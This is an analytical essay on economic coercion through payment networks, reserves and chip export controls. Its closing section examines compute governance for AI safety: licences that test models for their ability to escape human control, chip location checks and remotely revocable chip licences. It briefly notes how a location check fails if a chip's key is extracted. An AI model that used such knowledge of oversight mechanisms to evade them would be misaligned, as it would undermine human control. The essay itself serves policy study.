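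Suppose a country's banks earn 100 by using both a home payment service and a global one that a more powerful country controls. Because much of their business goes through the global service, the home service stays small, and the banks would earn only 50 if they had to rely on it. The powerful country can therefore take 50 by threatening to cut them off. If the government bans the global service, all the business moves to the home service, which improves with the extra use, and the banks earn 60. Total earnings fall by 40, but the country keeps 60 instead of 50. Even limited use of the global service weakens the fallback, because it takes payments away from the home service.

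Every government reasons the same way, so all of them ban the global service and the powerful country loses its power. Without coercion, each country's banks would have kept the full 100, so the foreign countries are all worse off and the powerful country has gained nothing. It would do better if it could credibly promise to take only 20, because foreign banks would then keep 80 and their governments would let them stay.

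This stark result depends on strong assumptions. The powerful country takes everything above what the banks could earn without it. If they could keep 15 of that 50, they would have 65, and staying would be better than the ban. The model has only one powerful country, so other countries can't play it off against a rival. Governments choose once and can't revise that choice after the threat. No country in the model relies on the powerful country for military protection.

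The result also requires the home service to improve with use. If neither prices nor quality depend on how many people use something, the general version of the model implies that governments should leave firms alone instead, because the fallback is worth the same however much firms use it and a ban gains nothing. Clayton and colleagues call full exit an extreme outcome and expect only a tendency to move away from whatever the powerful country controls. By their logic, this tendency should be strongest in industries where scale matters most, such as payments and chipmaking.

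### A small alternative can be enough

A country can become much harder to coerce while still using the network for most of its business, because leverage falls steeply once a coercer's share drops a little below 100 percent. Clayton and colleagues also derive how much a country gains by moving one dollar of spending. In a simplified version of their formula, the reduction in the coercer's power is proportional to

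1 / [(s − 1)(1 − w)],

where s is the elasticity of substitution and w is the coercer's share of the foreign supply. With the average figures for the United States and its allies, this is 1/(0.78 × 0.22), or about 5.8, for finance and 1/(5 × 0.46), or about 0.43, for everything else. A dollar moved out of allied finance therefore does about 13 times as much good as a dollar moved out of allied goods.

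Clayton and colleagues recommend diversifying in the few sectors where dependence is greatest and keeping the rest of the network. A payment system that normally carries 5 percent of a country's business may exist mainly as a backup in case the other 95 percent stops. How much business an alternative could take over in an emergency is therefore a better test of the prediction than its market share, and Russia has had such an emergency.

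### What Russia's preparations achieved

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks that the United States had sanctioned. Russia set up a national company to process card payments and made the foreign brands send their domestic transactions through it. It also launched its own card, Mir. When Visa and Mastercard left the country in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked in shops at home.

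The Russian central bank's replacement for SWIFT, SPFS, did less. In April 2022 the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said that 52 foreign organisations in 12 countries had joined it, compared with more than 11,000 institutions on SWIFT. SPFS let sanctioned banks exchange messages with other Russian banks, so domestic payments continued, but it was little help in paying a supplier in Germany.

Russia's central bank tried to protect its reserves from sanctions by holding fewer dollars. It cut the dollar's share from more than 40 percent in 2017 to about 11 percent at the start of 2022. The shift would have protected Russia if the United States had acted alone, but about a third of the reserves were in euros, with smaller amounts in pounds and yen. The United States and its allies acted together and froze about half of the total. Russia kept control mainly of its gold, which was in Russia,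 and its yuan.

Clayton and colleagues think these preparations help explain why the 2022 sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. They base this on an estimate that the allies' financial power over Russia roughly halved, but the data behind it are weak. In their preferred series, Belgium is Russia's largest foreign supplier of financial services in 2024. In Russia's own figures, the allies' share fell after 2014, recovered and then dropped to zero, probably because Russia stopped reporting.

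Oil and gas revenue is a competing explanation for how Russia coped. In 2022, high export volumes and prices pushed its current-account surplus to a record of more than $200 billion, and Gazprombank could still receive payments. A country that earns that much foreign currency can survive the loss of many of its banks' connections. The evidence is consistent with the new systems keeping payments moving inside Russia while energy sales paid for imports.

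Payment systems that needed foreign partners remained exposed to US pressure. Russia's Mir cards worked in Turkey and several other countries until September 2022, when the US Treasury warned that banks making new agreements with the card's operator risked sanctions. Large Turkish banks then stopped accepting the cards. An alternative network protects a country from a cut-off at home, but foreign banks will use it only if the business is worth the risk of losing access to the dollar.

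### China's payment system

China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, in 2015 to clear payments in yuan. It handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024. CHIPS, its dollar counterpart in New York, handles that much in about 13 working days. CIPS also still depends partly on the Western system, because many of its indirect members send their payment instructions over SWIFT.

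A foreign exporter who accepts yuan needs a use for them. Clayton and colleagues see China's gradual opening of its bond market partly as a response to this problem, because it lets foreigners hold yuan in bonds and sell the bonds when they need cash. India has also built its own messaging system. Clayton and colleagues consider all these systems inefficient substitutes for now, but they don't rule out a Chinese-led one reaching 10 percent of spending in many small and medium-sized countries.

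China has largely moved its own transactions out of the dollar. By 2024 its companies and households used yuan for more than half of their cross-border payments. Elsewhere the change is small. In 2025 the yuan's share of payments over SWIFT was around 3 percent, while the dollar's was nearly half. These figures understate the yuan because they leave out payments made outside SWIFT. Data on currency trading from the Bank for International Settlements don't have this gap, and they show that the dollar was on one side of 89 percent of trades in April 2025, slightly more than in 2022.

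CIPS also does not free its members from American pressure. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that dealt with Russia's war industry, and during 2024 several large Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, including some in yuan. Washington could not switch off CIPS, but the banks still risked losing their dollar business.

### Reserves and gold

The dollar's share of the world's reserves has not fallen faster since Russia's reserves were frozen, which suggests that the freeze did not scare other central banks away from the dollar. According to the International Monetary Fund, the share fell from about 71 percent at the end of 2000 to 59 percent at the end of 2021, or nearly 0.6 points a year. By the third quarter of 2025 it was about 57 percent, a fall of about 0.5 points a year since the freeze. Part of that fall came from the dollar losing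 value in 2025.

The yuan's share of reserves fell from nearly 3 percent in early 2022 to about 2 percent. Research by Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that only a quarter of the long shift out of the dollar went into yuan. The rest went into smaller currencies, such as the Australian and Canadian dollars and the South Korean won. Central banks that hold these currencies for better returns are diversifying, but nearly all the issuers belong to the group that acted against Russia, so holding them as a defence against joint sanctions would repeat Russia's mistake.

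The world total may not show what the governments most at risk are doing. China's reported holdings of US government bonds fell from more than $1 trillion at the end of 2021 to about $700 billion in autumn 2025. But China may have moved some of the bonds to accounts in Belgium or Luxembourg, where US statistics don't identify the owner.

Gold fits the prediction better. A central bank can keep it in its own vault, where no foreign government can freeze it. According to the World Gold Council, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, and about 860 tonnes in 2025. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell also found that countries tend to raise gold's share of their reserves when the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan sanction them, and that joint sanctions seem to have a larger effect than sanctions by one country.

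Fear of American sanctions can't explain all of central banks' gold buying. The largest reported buyer in 2024 was Poland, a close American ally that worries about Russia. Gold's share of reserves also rises when its price does, even if no central bank buys any.

### Allies that stayed

America's allies have tried at least once to create a way around its sanctions. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019. It was meant to match European sales to Iran against Iranian sales to Europe, so that no money would need to move between them. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its shareholders closed it in 2023. European companies had left Iran because they could lose their American business, and they didn't use INSTEX for the same reason.

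Current European projects aim to reduce narrower dependencies. The European Central Bank reported in 2025 that 13 of the 20 euro countries had no card scheme of their own and relied on international ones, chiefly Visa and Mastercard. The digital euro would be electronic central bank cash that people could spend in shops without those companies. In October 2025 the bank said it could issue the first digital euros in 2029 if EU lawmakers passed the necessary law in 2026. A group of European banks already runs Wero, a phone payment service, in several countries.

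These would protect a French shopper if Washington ordered the card companies to leave, but they wouldn't help a French bank that needs dollars. They also have purposes besides sovereignty. The digital euro project is partly a response to the decline of cash, and it began well before relations with Washington worsened in 2025.

Europe has made less progress in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European market and European providers about 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group in 2025. American companies now offer "sovereign" clouds with European staff and data centres, but the parent companies must still obey American law. Some customers have moved. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, a few months after its prosecutor lost access to his e-mail. A court with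 fewer than a thousand staff can switch far more easily than a bank with thousands of connected programs.

### Galileo

Europe once duplicated an American system, the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In the late 1990s European governments began planning their own satellites, partly because they feared Washington might switch off or degrade the signal in a crisis and partly to build up their space industry. The Pentagon objected, and in December 2001 Deputy Defence Secretary Paul Wolfowitz warned European defence ministers in a letter that the new system could interfere with military use of GPS.

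Europe and the United States settled the dispute in 2004. Europe moved its open signal to a frequency pattern that American forces could jam in a war zone without jamming their own signal, and the United States accepted the project. Galileo started its first services in December 2016, after Europe had spent roughly €10 billion, nearly all of it public money.

Europeans still use GPS alongside Galileo, because modern phones combine signals from both systems to get a more accurate position. Galileo's owners therefore never had to persuade anyone to give up GPS. A new payment system is harder to establish, because it is useless to a bank until the bank's partners join too. This difference explains much of why Galileo succeeded and INSTEX didn't, although Galileo also had far more money and faced less hostility from Washington.

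Galileo also became a hub that its owners could close. When Britain left the EU, Brussels barred it from Galileo's encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, although British companies had helped build the system. Britain studied building its own satellite system, which would have cost several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020.

### How far China has replaced foreign chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. Huang was campaigning against the export controls and had reason to stress the loss, but the share clearly fell. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

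Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips to replace the ones that US export controls block. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of those controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, partly because analysts disagree about how many of the chips used silicon that TSMC had made before it discovered that Huawei was the real buyer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's chips would supply about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's total would grow faster than Huawei's.

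Esposito and Sergi list several ways Beijing is trying to get around its lack of ASML's best machines. One is nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a circuit pattern onto silicon instead of projecting it with light. Another is to print each layer in several passes with older machines, which is slow and wastes more chips. China is also funding its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip, and that people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

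Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $5.5 billion that year on AI chips in China and $6.8 billion on computing power overseas, so more than half of the total would be spent abroad. ByteDance called the report inaccurate. Other Chinese companies rented less. If the proportion is roughly right, ByteDance, the leading Chinese developer, still depended on American chips while official policy promoted domestic ones. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres now puts its access to computing power abroad at risk.

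### Studies of firms

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, uses company records to look for the effect of controls. The Commerce Department's lists of restricted foreign parties included 732 separate Chinese entities, and a commercial database of business relationships recorded suppliers for 92 of them. The study compares American companies whose Chinese customers were added to a list with American exporters to China in the same industry and size group whose customers were not. Each comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after.

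The affected American suppliers dropped the listed customers, as the law required. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared future listings or resale by unlisted customers to listed ones. Banks similarly turned down legal business with Iran. Some of the decoupling therefore came from American companies cutting ties with Chinese customers rather than from Chinese companies leaving the American network.

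Suppliers didn't find replacement customers in America or allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent relative to the comparison firms. The average affected supplier lost 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, in the 20 trading days after a listing. The 156 suppliers in that part of the study lost about $130 billion in total.

The listed Chinese firms adjusted faster. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, especially those in US-allied countries. But the database counts relationships without measuring their quality, so a Chinese firm that swaps an excellent American component for a poor domestic one is recorded as having replaced its supplier.

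A second study, *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), used three AI language models to extract information from 1.2 million earnings calls and analysts' reports, including calls by Chinese firms. For each document, the models filled in about 55 fields, such as which government had imposed a measure and whether the firm had changed its prices. They recorded a rise in research only if the firm itself attributed it to export controls, not if it mentioned the two separately.

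Among 1,937 observations in the March 2026 version, Chinese firms on the receiving end of controls were about 33 percentage points more likely to report such a rise than other Chinese firms that discussed controls. The gap was only about 3 points among non-Chinese firms. Pflueger (2026), in *Discussion*, presented newer figures from 4,573 observations, with gaps of 37 points for Chinese firms and 18 for the others. The effect among Chinese firms remained in the larger sample, but it no longer looks so specific to China.

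The Chinese firms said that the research was meant to produce substitutes for what they had lost. According to *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, the firms also reported buying some chips from South Korea and elsewhere in East Asia. One weakness of this evidence is that Chinese executives have good reason to tell investors and officials that their companies are answering American pressure with research, because that is what the government wants to hear. Only a quarter of the listed Chinese firms in the sample ever discussed export controls.

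### Was China leaving anyway?

China wanted to make its own chips long before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 it created a national investment fund for the industry, with about 139 billion yuan in its first round. The Made in China 2025 plan followed in 2015, and related targets called for the country to meet 70 percent of its chip needs by 2025. The order for state companies to replace American software, which *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2024, dates from September 2022, a month before the controls. So a rise in Chinese research after 2022 doesn't prove that the controls caused it.

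But American pressure also began before 2022. Chinese companies had already learned from the bans on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 that they could lose their suppliers within days. Before those bans, the subsidies had achieved little. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, met about 13 percent of the country's chip demand in 2011 and 17 percent in 2021.

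Critics of the controls base their argument on that slow start. Beijing wanted domestic chips, but companies bought better ones from Nvidia when they could, and Chinese chipmakers lacked customers who would help them improve. The controls gave them those customers. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, adds that companies short of resources depend more on the state and so have more reason to pursue its priorities. On this account, without the controls China would still buy most of its AI chips from Nvidia, and its own industry would be smaller and weaker.

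Defenders of the controls think Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Chinese chips were good enough, as it has done to foreign firms in other markets. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories, and SMIC might have had ASML's best machines for years. China would then have had both more foreign chips and better domestic ones. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, defended the controls in 2024 by saying that Chinese chip technology was "years behind what we have in the United States".

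Critics and defenders of the controls partly measure different things. Suppose China would have had 100 units of computing power without the controls, 10 of them from Chinese chips, and with the controls has 40, of which 25 are from Chinese chips. Critics can point out that domestic output is two and a half times what it would have been, and that the domestic share is more than 60 percent instead of 10, while defenders can point out that the total is less than half what it would have been. The example assumes that domestic output would have been 10 without the controls, but the real disagreement is over whether it would have been above or below 25.

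### Evidence that could separate the accounts

One way to test whether coercion makes countries leave the network is to compare products that faced the same Chinese policy but different American rules. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for an older case in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. In 2006 the United States proposed controls on 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China. After a review it dropped 18 categories, and in June 2007 it imposed controls on the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled goods with firms that had been importing only the dropped ones.

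Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other suppliers didn't make up the loss. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their applications for patents related to the controlled goods. The increase in research came mainly from firms not owned by the state, so it is harder to attribute to government orders.

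This is the best evidence that controls themselves cause Chinese firms to do more research, but it has limits as evidence about AI chips. Officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military, and Beijing may have been promoting the militarily useful ones more heavily, since it had launched a major programme for homegrown technology in 2006. Patents are also weak evidence of whether a product works. A firm can patent many improvements to chip equipment and still be unable to print the finest circuits. The 2007 rule left most foreign know-how available to Chinese firms, whereas the controls since 2022 also cover the machines that a domestic industry would need.

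Lifting a control offers another test. If Chinese companies go back to American chips as soon as they can, the controls had made them buy domestic ones. If they stay away, either their preferences or their government's policy has changed. The H200 comes close to such a test. Exporters asked Washington for permission to ship millions of advanced chips to China, which suggests strong demand from private companies, and Beijing then stopped most of the H200s. So by 2026, Chinese state policy was a large part of what kept companies from buying American chips. Critics can reply that three years of controls had convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable, and we can't tell from the H200 episode what Beijing would have done without them.

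Industries that never faced American controls provide a rough comparison. China became the world's leading producer of solar panels and electric cars through subsidies, scale and a large home market, without any foreign ban on the technology. That supports the view that Chinese policy could have been enough without American controls. But China has also spent heavily on commercial aircraft for almost two decades, and its main airliner still flies with Western engines. Advanced chips look more like aircraft than solar panels, since they need thousands of specialised inputs. Purchasing records from before 2018 would be better evidence than these analogies, because they would show whether Chinese cloud companies were already planning to switch suppliers and whether Beijing was already pressing them to.

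### What a partial exit does for China

The argument that a small alternative removes much of a coercer's power relies on a formula that assumes a buyer who loses one supplier can get as much as it wants from the others at the old price. This is close to true for a small country that moves its payments to CIPS, because the system can carry more messages at little extra cost. AI chips are different because the main alternative comes from Chinese factories, which can't expand quickly without machines that the controls also restrict. If Chinese chips met a tenth of China's needs, a complete cut-off would hurt the country far more than the formula implies.

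A government that is short of chips can still decide who gets them. Beijing can send domestic processors first to the armed forces, the security services and state laboratories, and leave private companies to wait for Nvidia chips or rent computing power abroad. American officials justify the controls mainly by the danger these state users pose, yet even a small domestic supply can protect those users from the controls.

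## Whether a chip control built for AI safety would be turned to other uses

American chip controls depend mainly on who the buyer is. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have proposed controls that would depend on what the buyer does with the chips and would apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones. No government has run such a control on a large scale, so predictions about whether one would be turned to other uses rely on the history of controls on payments, cables and chips.

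### Why compute looks governable

Developers train AI models with data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is easier to govern because it can be detected, withheld and counted, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

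Large training runs are detectable because they need many chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. The largest runs now use hundreds of times more. Compute is excludable because two companies can't own the same chip, and a government can refuse to let either buy it. Its supply is concentrated in a few firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

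Engineers can estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and how long they run. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

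The safety argument for acting this early is that nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread. A government that knew about every large training run could require tests before a model's release and withhold chips from developers who refused. Sastry and colleagues also warned that governments could use the same power to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes this warning in arguing for shared, auditable control.

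The main proposals would give their operators different powers:

| Proposal | What the operator could see | What the operator could stop | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks at cloud companies | Who rents chips, and for how many hours | New or continuing rentals | Near term |
| Location checks on exported chips | Roughly where each chip is | Nothing directly, though the seller could refuse further sales | In early use |
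| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Training beyond a set limit | Needs research |
| Controlled deployment | Whether a model is running on approved chips with its safeguards on | Copying the model or running it elsewhere | Needs research |
| Operating licences built into chips | Whether a chip has a valid licence | All use of the chip | Needs research |
| Treaty limits on training | Declared chips and large training runs in member countries | Training above the agreed limit | Early proposals |

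The readiness ratings are Ansari's, except the one for location checks, which Nvidia has begun to use. Controlled deployment comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure processor attached to each AI chip to enforce whatever rules the parties agree on.

Each proposal has gaps. A customer turned away by one cloud company can split the work among several others. Software can tell AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The treaty proposals need the least mature technology. They include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "pause button" that would cap training through limits built into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it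 would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Until then, a government that wanted a safety control would have to rely mostly on export licences, customer checks and its own officials' judgement.

### A safety licence run by one government

Suppose Congress passes a law after a serious AI accident. Any data centre in the world with more than 10,000 advanced American chips needs an annual licence. The operator has to let American officials test each model trained there for its ability to help make biological weapons or escape human control. It also has to report where its chips are and who rents them. An operator that fails to meet these requirements gets no more chips. The rule is the same for companies in Texas and Vietnam, so this is a safety use. One agency in the Commerce Department runs the scheme.

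A chip control could drift from its safety purpose if the law behind it is worded broadly. Congress can't list every danger in advance, so it might let the agency refuse a licence to any data centre that "threatens national security". Officials could later use that wording to refuse a Vietnamese operator because its largest customer competes with an American firm, even if the operator's models had passed every test. Presidents have used the emergency powers law of 1977 both to trace terrorists' money and to sanction judges in The Hague. The export control law of 2018 also gives the president broad authority, with no expiry date. But on the public record, the tracing programme kept largely to its purpose under the 1977 law. Narrower wording doesn't guarantee restraint either, since the Treasury used a human rights programme against a Brazilian judge. These cases are strong evidence that broad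 wording permits drift, but weak evidence that it causes drift.

The agency's other aims could also affect its decisions. The Commerce Department promotes American exports as well as restricting some of them, so its officials may go easier on an operator that buys American chips than on one that plans to switch to Huawei's. Mixed aims are easy to find, as in the FCC's cable rules, which pursue both security and American leadership in AI. In September 2026 the United States and China were planning their first official talks on AI of President Trump's second term. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes an agenda that included AI-directed cyberattacks and the theft of American companies' intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was expected to lead the American side, had already described an earlier chip restriction as a bargaining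 tool. This evidence is only moderate, because it rarely shows that mixed aims changed an agency's decision. A separate safety agency might not have prevented the ZTE reversal, because President Trump himself intervened to rescue the company.

By its third year, an agency enforcing such a control would have inspectors, legal experience and a database showing which companies and countries depend on which data centres. Trade negotiators would find that database useful. Officials have a strong record of reusing what they have already built, especially for chips. US officials wrote one foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone, then used the same method for advanced chips worldwide. The Treasury built up staff and bank relationships to act against terrorists and Iran, then used them for later sanctions. Reuse of data is harder to trace because it usually happens in secret. For example, the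 Treasury's limits on searching SWIFT's records did not bind the National Security Agency, which reportedly had its own access.

The agency also loses little when it refuses a licence, because operators pay for the tests and go without the chips. Financial sanctions support this part of the argument well, since banks do most of the enforcement and the sanctions lists grew quickly. Chip controls are different because Nvidia loses sales and can fight back. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Jim Banks said in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat an earlier bill of his. A safety licence might therefore become strict for small customers and lenient for the largest ones, which would do little for safety if the largest customers trained the most dangerous models.

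Rivals would struggle to tell whether the tests were fair, because officials couldn't publish detailed questions about making a pathogen without helping the people they want to stop, and developers could train a model to pass any test they had seen. If a Chinese-owned data centre failed, its owner would have to trust the American testers. China has had little reason to do so, since the controls it has faced were mainly strategic. When Senate leaders moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The evidence of distrust is strong, but it comes from controls aimed at China, so it can't show how Beijing would react to a rule that American companies also had to obey.

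Finally, an opponent could bargain over the licence. China might restrict magnet exports and ask Washington to license Chinese data centres abroad without safety tests. The magnet shortage would hurt at once, while the accident the tests are meant to prevent might never happen. The evidence for this kind of drift is the most direct, since the United States eased several chip curbs in 2025 while bargaining over minerals. It kept its strictest ones, so officials do protect the controls they value most. How much they valued a safety test would depend on how seriously they took the danger.

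### CoCom's growing lists

The Cold War provides a longer record of a control that began with a fairly clear military purpose. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal arrangement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. From 1949 to 1994, its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, gives three reasons why the lists grew.

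Officials found it hard to separate military from civilian technology. In the 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products, such as computers and heavy trucks, to the know-how for making them, which served both civilian and military factories. The Pentagon-commissioned Bucy Report of 1976 argued that even commercial computers should be under export controls, because their widespread use would raise the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

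Washington also used the controls for wider foreign policy. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. At other times, State Department officials wanted to relax controls to encourage arms agreements. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy left them unable to rely on contracts, and allied governments objected that Washington was disguising foreign policy as security policy.

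Members of Congress added to the pressure by publicising cases in which Western goods had reached the Soviet military. In one case, Soviet units in Afghanistan used trucks from a factory with Western equipment. Officials responded by restricting more goods, to be safe. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers even though, as *The Economist* put it, "they could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

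CoCom's controls shrank as well as grew. Members cut the lists in 1954 and 1958 and again as the Cold War ended. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions a year. One exception let an American firm sell the Soviet Union precision grinding machines that probably improved Soviet missile guidance. The controls tightened when fear of the Soviet Union rose and loosened when governments wanted better relations or more trade, and either change could work against the original purpose.

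Regulators would also have a legitimate reason to widen a safety licence over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a threshold of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,250 within three years to catch the same danger. The scheme would then cover many more companies for the same purpose, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that the purpose had not changed.

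### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require a hardware-related control of this kind, though for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips check whether the chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding it and two related bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, but Congress had not yet released the final text.

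The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules.

The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose the method, with options including signals that reveal a chip's location, attestations by companies and periodic inspections. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose a first requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman objects that inspections need only be "periodic", since a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming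 can hide the chips.

A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a server. At the speed of light in a cable, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can only delay the answer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

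Nvidia already has software that does something similar. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 processors and combines signal delays with data that the servers report about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). A Georgetown University research centre estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one building from the next (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

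The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has acknowledged the smuggling that the bill addresses, telling senators on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

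The bill's purpose is strategic, because it protects a rule about which countries may have chips. Its use could also shift from strategy to safety, as some people hope. Rehman wants Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip, which the bill allows but does not require, because the records could later help verify an AI treaty. But any country that signed such a treaty would know that its rival had built the system to keep chips away from China.

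Bargaining may also shape the bill before it becomes law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and he expected Congress and the president to make policy concessions to each other (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

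### Chips that someone else can switch off

An operating licence would go much further than a location check. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits are spread across the chip, and each holds an allowance of computing that runs down as the chip works. The owner needs a new, validly signed digital licence to get more, and the chip stops if the allowance runs out first. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 400 million of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 percent. Nobody has built a working prototype.

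Such a licence would be useful in an emergency, because it could stop a dangerous training run on chips that the operator already owned. It would also give Washington more power over buyers. Today, a buyer's chips keep working after Washington refuses further sales. If they needed a new licence every month, Washington could stop all of them within a month, and each sale would add to its power over the buyer. Suppliers of some other services already have this kind of power. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* cites Elon Musk's ability to turn Starlink satellite coverage in Ukraine on and off.

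Buyers would take into account the risk that Washington might switch off their chips. Suppose an American chip is worth 100 to a buyer over its lifetime and costs 30, while a Chinese chip is worth 60 and costs 25. The buyer gains 70 from the American chip and 35 from the Chinese one. If the buyer thinks there is a probability p that Washington will switch the American chip off soon after delivery, its expected gain from that chip falls to 100(1 − p) − 30, which is less than the gain from the Chinese chip once p exceeds 35 percent. If the Chinese chip improves until it is worth 80 and still costs 25, that threshold falls to 15 percent. An army would probably accept much less risk, since it could lose all its chips at once in the crisis it had bought them for.

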